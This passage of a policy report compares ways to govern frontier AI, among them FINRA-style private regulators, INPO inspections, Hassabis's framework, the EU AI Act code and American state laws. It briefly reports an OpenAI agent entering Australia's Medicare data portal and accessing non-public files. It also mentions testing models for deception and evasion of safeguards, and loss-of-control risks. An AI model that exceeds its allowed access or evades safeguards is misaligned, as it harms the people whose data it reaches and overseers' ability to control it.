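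Maple then has to pay FINRA's fees and obey its rules. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the SEC control over both. FINRA can raise a fee as soon as it files the change with the SEC, which has 60 days to suspend it. Most new rules need the SEC's approval first. The SEC publishes FINRA's draft, invites comments and normally decides within 45 or 90 days, but a disputed rule can take up to 240. The SEC has to approve any rule that is consistent with the securities laws, even if it would have preferred a different one. But it can rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, after giving notice and hearing objections.

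If FINRA's staff accuse Maple of overcharging customers, a FINRA panel hears the case and can fine, suspend or expel the firm. Maple can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can uphold the penalty, reduce it or cancel it. An appeal to the SEC doesn't automatically put the penalty on hold, so Maple could be out of business before any public official has looked at its case.

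| | A golf club | FINRA |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Golfers can play elsewhere | Brokers who deal with the public must join |
| Turning someone away | The members decide | The SEC can order FINRA to admit the applicant |
| Making rules | The members vote | The SEC approves most rules and can rewrite them |
| Expulsion | The golfer loses the use of one course | The broker loses most or all of its business |
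| Failures by the body itself | Members can complain or leave | The SEC can censure FINRA, remove its directors or revoke its registration |

FINRA has much more power than a club because firms must join it and it can expel them. Maple signed a membership form, but it had no other way to do business, so its signature does very little to justify FINRA's power over it. That power has to rest on the law that Congress passed and on the SEC's supervision. Under the U.S. Code's *Report on oversight of national securities associations*, the head of Congress's audit office must in turn evaluate the SEC's oversight every three years.

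FINRA's board is meant to protect the public too. Its by-law, *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, requires more public governors than industry governors. FINRA's pages give public governors 11 or 12 of the 22 seats and the industry ten. A public governor can't have a material business relationship with a broker. But *FINRA Governance Review*, by PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, warns that someone with no such relationship may still share the industry's beliefs and defend the public less vigorously. A retired bank executive, for example, could easily meet the formal requirement.

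### How the government came to supervise more closely

Congress at first let the securities industry govern itself with little interference. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes William O. Douglas, SEC chairman in the 1930s, as saying that "Government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". This hands-off approach missed failures that later came to light, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the industry's rules and discipline.

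Even that wasn't enough to prevent a serious failure at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. Nasdaq dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost always avoided the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. A customer who bought and resold 1,000 shares would have paid dealers at least $250 instead of $125.

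The association was supposed to police these dealers, but they had a great deal of influence over it. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to enforce its rules. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and gave people from outside the industry a larger role in running it.

Supporters and critics of self-regulation can both cite this case. The private body failed because it was too close to the companies it regulated, and the failure ended because a public agency had the power to investigate it and force it to change. A similar body for AI would need a supervisor with the same powers.

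### Inspections by fellow operators in the nuclear industry

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has less formal power than FINRA but has strongly influenced its members. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. One company's accident had damaged them all. Public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

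The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Every company that operated an American nuclear plant had joined. About every two years, INPO sent each plant a team that included experienced staff from other utilities. The team watched people work for a couple of weeks, discussed problems with managers and rated the plant. INPO kept the ratings from the public, but the industry's chief executives learned how their plants compared at their annual meeting, and none of them wanted to have the worst one.

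Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities jointly own, also takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. Federal rules require plant operators to carry insurance, so an operator can't simply ignore INPO.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can close a plant, stood behind INPO. Rees shows how much this mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the company's board how badly its executives had responded, and the two most senior ones soon left. INPO's knowledge of the plant made its criticism hard to rebut, but the company acted on it only after the NRC closed the plant.

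INPO's inspections don't catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed in time.

Like the utilities, AI developers have a reason to care about one another's safety, because a disaster caused by one company's model could turn the public against all of them. But the utilities of the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so an inspector from another company was rarely a competitor. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would learn things that Anthropic could use. Nuclear inspectors also had decades of engineering knowledge and a physical plant to inspect. The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj points out in his Live Science article that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms.

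Secret ratings like INPO's are also harder to defend for AI. Managers may speak more openly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, and people who lived near a nuclear plant could rely on the NRC's own inspections. AI has no comparable agency, so a confidential rating would leave the public dependent on the developers' word, even if the inspectors did excellent work.

*Wall Street as Community of Fate*, a law review article that draws on Rees's work with Neil Gunningham, proposed making the financial industry directly responsible for preventing financial crises. The difficulty in both finance and AI is making companies believe they will suffer for each other's mistakes. The utilities learned this quickly from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

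### The constitutional objection

American law limits how much power Congress can hand to a private body. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had allowed the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of most miners, to set maximum working hours that bound the whole industry. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the power went to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the competitors they were regulating.

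Congress tried again with a law that let coal producers propose minimum prices but had a public commission decide whether to approve or change them. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). Since then, courts have broadly allowed private bodies to help an agency regulate as long as the agency remains in charge.

The SEC's control over FINRA's rules fits this pattern well, but its control over expulsions is more doubtful. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA was using a fast procedure to expel a brokerage firm that it accused of breaking an earlier order, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. The federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional, since expulsion could destroy the firm before the government had made any decision. The court let FINRA continue its hearing in the meantime.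 The ruling concerned a temporary order, so it did not settle whether the procedure, or FINRA as a whole, is constitutional.

Horse racing has produced a similar dispute. In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled in 2022 that the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change them.

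In 2024 the same court accepted the new arrangement for making rules but rejected the one for enforcing them, because the Authority could investigate people, search their premises and punish them, and the FTC became involved only at the end. Two other appeals courts had upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set these rulings aside and told the lower courts to reconsider them in light of its recent decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case, the Court allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the company gave advice and did calculations while a federal agency made the decisions.

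A private AI body could therefore write draft rules and run tests without much constitutional difficulty, as long as an agency had the final say on anything compulsory. It is less clear whether the body could impose a serious penalty before the agency reviewed it. A law that required the agency's approval before a ban took effect would be much safer constitutionally.

For AI, though, the waiting period could be dangerous. Suppose a test finds on day 20 of a 30-day review that a model can help people make a biological weapon. If the developer may release the model on day 30 unless the agency has acted, the agency has ten days to understand the finding and decide. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the agency can't get them back later. Congress could address this by barring the model's release during a short, fixed period for the agency's review. The agency would then have to decide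 quickly, and the developer would know when it could go to court.

The Cato Institute argues that the public supervision that makes a private body constitutional also brings the approvals, appeals and delays the body was supposed to avoid. It proposes several smaller bodies, each under an agency that knows the subject. One for cybersecurity might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. These bodies would test models and develop standards, while a federal agency would make any decision to punish a company or keep a model off the market, or at least review it promptly before it took effect.

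Splitting the work this way would give each private body less power. But a general-purpose model may be dangerous in several fields, and its developer would then have to deal with several bodies before a release. The Cato Institute accepts that companies might also seek out the most lenient body. Cato proposes that CAISI set a common minimum for all the tests, which would help, but CAISI would need far more money than it has.

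Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, prefers a single body with a single supervisor. Part of his argument is that a private board could offer more protection from political pressure than the SEC. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but the president couldn't dismiss the members of a private board. That protection is attractive after the government's treatment of Anthropic, but it also means that voters can't hold the board responsible through the president. Thomas's supervisor could still veto candidates for the board, approve its rules and enforce the law directly, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

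### Hassabis's framework

By summer 2026, the American government was already restricting AI models case by case. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately admitted that they could not maintain a completely hands-off policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published proposals for federal rules in June, and Google's proposal used FINRA's structure.

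On 14 July Demis Hassabis published a plan of his own. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body that would work like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that passes certain thresholds counts as a frontier model. Its developer could be American or foreign, and the model open or closed.
2. The developer shares the model up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
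3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or evades its safeguards. It works with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security is involved.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

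The fourth step would turn a testing service into something like FINRA. Developers could ignore the body until then, but afterwards they would need its approval to sell their main product in the world's largest economy. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were reliable enough for this change. A legislature should, because otherwise the companies that helped design the tests would decide when their competitors had to pass them.

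He takes some precautions against industry control. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the federal government would oversee it. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later write its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Models below the frontier, including those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

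The first step could let the body bring a competitor under its rules, or leave one out, by moving a benchmark threshold. Thomas would therefore give this decision to the public supervisor and begin with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training computation, which officials can check more easily than a contested benchmark.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. Thomas adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the new body would report to the SEC. The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator, but it has no staff who can judge whether a model threatens biosecurity.

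The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李, summarising reporting by The Information in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reports that Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

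### The Standards Authority without a government

The three companies' answer is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, clarify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The companies hadn't decided whether it would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, and Stan notes that nobody had explained what enforcement powers it would have. No reliable report of a launch had appeared by 2 December 2026, although some unreliable websites have reported that the Authority already exists.

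Without government backing, the Authority would avoid the problem in *Carter Coal*, because Congress would not be giving it any power. It would also lack everything in the right-hand column of the FINRA table. No law would make developers join, and no agency like the SEC would overturn an unfair decision or punish the Authority for neglecting its work. It would be more like INPO, but without the NRC or the insurer.

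The Authority could still acquire power over companies that never agreed to it. If enough customers insisted on its certificate, it would have much of FINRA's power without any of the supervision that FINRA is under.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July response to Hassabis from the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy identify five problems that any such body has to solve. They were thinking of a body under federal supervision, and most of the problems are worse without that supervision.

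| Problem | Hassabis's framework | The planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the industry | Mostly industry money, but with federal oversight and some independent experts on the board | Three developers are designing it and considering its first leaders |
| Secret findings about national security | Tests with federal agencies and national laboratories | Division of work with CAISI undecided |
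| Legitimacy with the public and with allies | An American body that might lead to international standards | No legislature, American or foreign, has authorised it |
| Access to models, and enough experts | Voluntary access that later becomes compulsory | Developers can refuse access |
| Reliable measurement | Tests that change about every quarter, some of them secret | It would set the thresholds; its role in testing is undecided |

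The companies' choice of leaders will affect the body's independence. They have discussed candidates including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Those considered for scientific adviser include METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. According to 李, the companies had not formally approached everyone on the list.

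Barnes would bring as much relevant experience as anyone. But the Authority plans to accredit auditors, and METR would be an obvious candidate, so she would have to stay out of that decision. Such conflicts of interest are likely to be common in a field with so few experts. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think the shortage of people who can test frontier models is an even tighter constraint than access to the models.

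They also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A private office would have to defend itself against foreign intelligence services. It might also discover something that officials wanted to classify, and if its staff had no security clearances, it could lose the right to discuss its most important finding.

Their first recommendation is to fund different jobs separately. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but no AI company should fund the people who define "safe". The Standards Authority, as its founders have described it, would do the opposite, because developers would set up the body that writes the standards. A foundation or government grant could pay for writing the standards even if the companies paid for everything else.

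Public acceptance may be harder to get. People who worry about losing their jobs or their privacy may not trust a body that tests only for the dangers that companies and security agencies fear. The Authority could fairly answer that it has a narrow task and should do it well, as long as it doesn't present its certificate as proof that a model is good for society.

Competitors also object. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" and said the dispute was over who writes the rules, according to The Straits Times. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face the first round of assessments, but they might later have to meet standards they had no part in writing.

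### Expertise, speed and the limits of self-regulation

The best argument for a private body is that it can hire the right people. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. Congress could give a public agency the same freedom to hire and the same industry funding, as Thomas acknowledges, but it has repeatedly given these advantages to private regulators and never to a public agency that regulates directly.

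Speed is the other advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rule-making, though it recalls that the same newspaper had a year earlier published a case for abolishing such bodies as unaccountable. But a closely supervised private body isn't always fast. If each new test needed the same kind of approval as a disputed FINRA rule, approval could take 240 days. Hassabis wants to update the tests about every three months, so two newer versions could be due before the first was approved.

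Securities law contains a possible solution. FINRA's interpretations of its existing rules take effect as soon as it files them, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. An AI law could treat tests the same way. The supervisor would set the acceptable level of danger by approving a rule that models must not give substantial help to people making biological weapons. The private body's experts would decide how to measure that danger and could change the test questions as often as needed.

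*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues that self-regulatory organisations can play a limited part in governing AI but can't replace public oversight. Steele worries that the wrong arrangement would lock in the advantages of a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Nasdaq case supports him. The dealers' association had the expertise to notice what its members were doing, but outside economists exposed them.

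A defender of the Standards Authority can answer that Congress hasn't created a public regulator, so the realistic alternative for now is nothing. For much the same reason, *Governing AI Without Agencies* predicts that organised self-regulation will be one of the main ways of governing American AI in the near future, with antitrust law as its chief constraint. Tam reports in *United States* that none of the bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits or tests before release had become law by late November.

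This is a good reason to start the Authority, but not to give it the final say. Its founders could make it easier for a government to take over its supervision later by publishing its rules and decisions, admitting any developer that meets the conditions, and writing into its constitution that it will submit to a public supervisor when Congress creates one. The danger is that legislators will see a working private body and conclude that they no longer need to act. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information, in 李's summary, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding another organisation.

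### What a state can give a private verifier

A government can also license several private regulators and let companies choose among them. Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed in *Regulatory Markets* that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from a private regulator. Elected officials would set the required outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find the best way of achieving them. Gillian Hadfield was working with OpenAI at the time and Jack Clark with Anthropic, but they agreed that industry self-regulation fails to make companies answer to democratic demands.

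California's SB 813 applies a voluntary form of this idea. In the version that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general could recognise a private organisation as a verifier after reviewing its plan for judging AI risks. The verifier could then certify developers that met its standards and withdraw the certificate if they stopped doing so. The attorney general could withdraw recognition from a verifier that ignored its own plan, lost its independence from the industry or failed to keep up with changes in the technology.

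Recognition was valuable in that version because a certified developer could use its certificate as a defence if someone sued it over an injury or damage to property. If a developer thought it had a 2% chance of having to pay $500 million in damages, a certificate that removed this risk would be worth about $10 million to it. A verifier without the state's recognition couldn't offer anything comparable.

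This gives developers a strong reason to accept outside checks voluntarily. But an injured person who had no say in the arrangement might lose a claim because a private company had judged the model safe. Developers would also prefer the verifier that gave them the same protection for the least trouble, much as banks once looked for the most generous rating agency. A milder rule would treat the certificate as evidence that the developer took reasonable care and let the victim prove otherwise. Certification would still help developers, but a carelessly issued certificate would protect them less.

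AB 1405 gives auditors much less. In its 2025 version, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill required anyone carrying out an AI audit under state law to enrol with a state agency first. The agency would publish a list of enrolled auditors and collect reports of misconduct. Enrolment would let an auditor carry out these audits, but it wouldn't protect the auditor's clients from lawsuits or show that the state had tested the auditor's competence.

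A register of this kind is useful mainly because it lets customers and officials find out who is responsible for an audit and whether anyone has complained. It could mislead them if auditors advertised their registration as a mark of quality. The state can reasonably check auditors less thoroughly before listing them than it would check a verifier whose certificate can defeat a lawsuit, because it takes on less responsibility by listing them.

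## Safety duties imposed by law

A developer can't ignore a legal mandate as easily as it can ignore a private body whose certificate it doesn't want. In 2026 the European Union began to enforce safety duties for the most capable AI models, Illinois became the third American state to adopt such duties, and Australia announced plans for its own.

### What a law adds, and what could justify it

Suppose five developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks before releasing them, but a sixth, Juniper, refuses. The five can criticise Juniper or stop sharing warnings with it. If a legislature makes the tests compulsory, Juniper has to run them even if it disagrees, and a regulator can fine it for refusing. Juniper also gains some protection. It can read the published rule in advance, and it can ask a court to overrule the regulator's decision if the regulator misreads the law or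 the evidence. A company that gives in to an official's private threat usually has neither protection.

Since Juniper never consented, the law needs another justification. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. If attackers use Juniper's model to shut down a hospital, they harm a party that never bought the model or accepted the risk, so Mill's principle provides a reason to restrain Juniper.

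Mill's principle doesn't settle who may restrain Juniper, or how strictly. Someone who lives next to a factory may have good reason to object to its smoke, but that doesn't entitle her to set the emission limit for the whole country. People disagree about how much danger is tolerable, and a legislature has a better claim to decide than Juniper's competitors do, because the hospital's patients and Juniper's staff both helped to elect it. A mandate must therefore have democratic authority and address a real danger to outsiders. A law that kept a harmless start-up off the market would be unjustified even if an elected legislature passed it.

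### The European Union's duties and its code

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2025. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes two levels of duty. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

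The Act doesn't specify which tests are enough, so a *code of practice* provides the detail. The idea seems to have come from France, Germany and Italy, which in 2023 proposed what they called mandatory self-regulation. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models, appointed thirteen unpaid independent experts to write the code. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and the experts took several rounds of comments before the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025.

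Developers had more access to the experts than other participants did. They had their own workshops, while most others had written comments and a few large meetings where only some could speak. But the experts were free to adopt rules that most participants disliked, and nobody voted on the text. The experts also promised not to disclose details of the drafting for five years without the AI Office's permission, so until then they can't explain why a safeguard disappeared between two drafts unless the Office agrees.

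The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called the copyright rules "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

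A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to report its own safety measures and explain why they are sufficient, for example by comparing them with the code point by point. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code. They can withdraw at any time, and the Commission will ask them to sign again if the text changes.

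Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in stages:

1. It can require a provider to supply documents and information.
2. If the answers aren't good enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can ask the provider to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model.
4. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

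The second stage gives the European Commission more access than METR had when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for a model's weights and for any access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. When it appoints an expert, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous twelve months.

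Before it imposes a fine, the Commission has to send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and provide the documents it relies on. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. Under the AI Act's penalty clause, which the European Commission's *Article 101* reproduces, the court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One set covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

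These are questions rather than penalties, and it is too early to say how firmly the Commission will follow them up. Uuk also describes an open letter warning that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urging the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The EU also faces political pressure against firm enforcement. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, recalls that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law.

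### Whether the code is voluntary

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. Suppose a developer would spend €10 million on safety measures whether it followed the code or used its own methods, but using its own methods would add €3 million for explaining them and answering extra questions. The Act requires safety measures whether or not the developer signs, so refusing to sign would cost it the extra €3 million.

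If checking an unfamiliar method really costs that €3 million, the code isn't coercive under Wertheimer's test, because no company has a right to regulation without inspection. It would be different if officials tried to frighten other companies into signing by sending Meta twice as many requests as they needed. They would then be using their power to inspect as a punishment.

The Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A lower fine is fair if the company made a serious effort to keep those commitments, because that effort is evidence of care. A discount for signing alone would pressure companies to sign without making anyone safer.

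Another complaint is that the code requires more than the Act does. When Meta refused to sign in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code went far beyond the law. In April, Verfassungsblog (2025) had published a similar legal criticism of the third draft, which argued that the Commission would exceed its powers if it approved that text unchanged. If these critics are right, companies that sign to avoid trouble take on duties that no parliament approved. The courts may never decide the question, because a company that has signed is unlikely to sue over it. But a company that objects can comply with the Act by other means, which makes the extra duties easier to defend.

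The Act (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", through a procedure that involves representatives of the member states. Lawyers aren't sure what this would mean, but on one reading companies could then prove compliance only by following the code. That would make the code compulsory in practice, and the Commission would owe the public a much better explanation of how the experts arrived at each rule.

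Companies must currently comply with the Act, but they can choose how to show that they do. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) calls the code a "co-regulatory instrument", which is a better description than "voluntary".

### Three American states and Australia

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that follow the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Australia's plan is less detailed, since the government had not published a draft law when it announced it on 10 November.

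| | Who is covered | Main duties | Outside audit | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | No | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California | Safety plans and transparency reports; report incidents within 72 hours | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
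| Illinois, SB 315 | Much as in California | As above; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone could soon die or be seriously injured | Yes, every year from 2028 | Civil fines, with a separate maximum for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
| Australia (proposed) | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia; no threshold yet | Security controls, risk management, published frameworks and rapid incident reports | Independent evaluation of models | "Significant penalties", amount not set | Not set |

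California's law prohibits large developers from violating their own published safety frameworks. This makes a voluntary policy enforceable without requiring the state to decide in detail what counts as safe. But because developers write their own frameworks, the law also gives them a reason to promise less.

New York weakened its law after passing it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments lowered the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for later violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. The final law also omits the outside audit that earlier drafts had required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor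 Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", which might explain clearer wording but not lower fines.

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in less than eleven minutes. If skipping a test let that developer launch a model a day early, it could gain far more than the fine. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. State fines can add up over several violations, and a company that is caught may lose customers, but state fines alone are too small to remove the incentive to race.

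Illinois has gone furthest in checking compliance. Each large developer must retain an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). However, an auditor that the developer chooses and pays is in the same position as the auditors in Gujarat before the experiment there. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Illinois also sets rules for access and for publishing the results, which should make a careless audit easier to notice. It would help more if a state agency assigned the auditors, and the legislature has some time to consider this before the first audits in 2028.

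Australia's proposal followed an incident that exposed outsiders to a risk they had not consented to. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The direct effects were minor, but Australians could do nothing in response because they didn't know a test had gone wrong.

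The Australian government wants a new regulator to enforce the duties and its AI Safety Institute to carry out the evaluations. This would avoid developers choosing their own evaluators. A review of the incident also recommended considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations.

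Companies might report less honestly if they expected their reports to be used as evidence against them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the review recommended that the government explore limits on its use of such reports, but that the announcement of the new duties didn't mention any. A reasonable compromise would protect companies that report mistakes promptly, unless they caused the harm deliberately or hid part of what happened.

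### The federal bills in the United States

Congress had not imposed comparable duties on frontier developers by late November 2026. The most important proposals were the June draft, which would require audits, and the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state laws with a federal version. Soares also mentions a proposal to make developers build in a "kill switch", a way to suspend a model that poses a severe risk. The Schiff–Banks antitrust bill would permit safety agreements but not require them.

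Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites. From January, they will decide which bills reach a vote. But President Trump has dismissed the safety concerns and can veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. A compromise that he would sign may well include limits on state AI laws. He has already tried to discourage such laws with an executive order, which he issued days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review.

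So far the three state laws are similar enough that a developer could meet most of their requirements with one safety framework and one team, though companies complain that they will have to follow different rules in every state. A federal law would still be fairer to people in the other 47 states, who currently depend on what three legislatures decided. But if only one official could enforce the federal law and states could no longer act, Americans might be less protected in practice, even if the written protections were stronger.

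### Objections to mandates

Critics of mandates often begin by objecting that developers understand their models better than officials do, so an official may order a useless test or miss a dangerous flaw. The EU's approach helps by requiring the company to explain why its method works, so the official only has to judge the explanation, though even that takes skill. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked of the people who would test models under Australia's plan, "Where are those people in the plan?" Hiring skilled staff depends partly on money, and New York will charge large developers to fund their own supervision. Because the charge is compulsory, developers can't withhold it from a regulator whose decisions they dislike.

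Rules can also become outdated if, for example, a legislature requires a test that the next model passes only because its developer trained it on the questions. Lawmakers can avoid this by putting the general duty in the statute and the methods in a code or regulation that is easier to change. The AI Office will review the EU code at least every two years, and New York has given a state office the power to make rules. But flexible laws tend to be vague, and Hochul complained about vagueness. If a developer can't tell what "adequate" testing means until the regulator rejects its tests, it loses much of the benefit of a published rule. Regulators can reduce this problem by publishing their interpretation before they penalise anyone for not following it.

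Large companies may also shape a law in their own favour. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* argues that AI companies mainly want regulation they design themselves. It cites Sam Bankman-Fried, then the head of a cryptocurrency business, who asked Congress in 2022 to put his industry under an underfunded agency instead of a more aggressive one. This is a good reason to examine what developers propose, but hardly a reason to prefer the private alternatives. A company that can influence a legislature can influence a standards body even more easily if it sits on the board. In the legislature, its opponents can at least testify and vote. xAI's complaint about copyright also shows that developers didn't get everything they wanted from the EU code.

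Safety laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the EU's rules apply to anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. DeepSeek therefore has to comply to sell there, whether or not it signs the code. Australia plans to cover every frontier company that operates in the country. But fines are difficult to collect from a company with no local assets, and nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. A mandate still covers more developers than a consortium that foreign companies don't join. Closing the remaining gaps would take agreements between governments, which the EU is seeking through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

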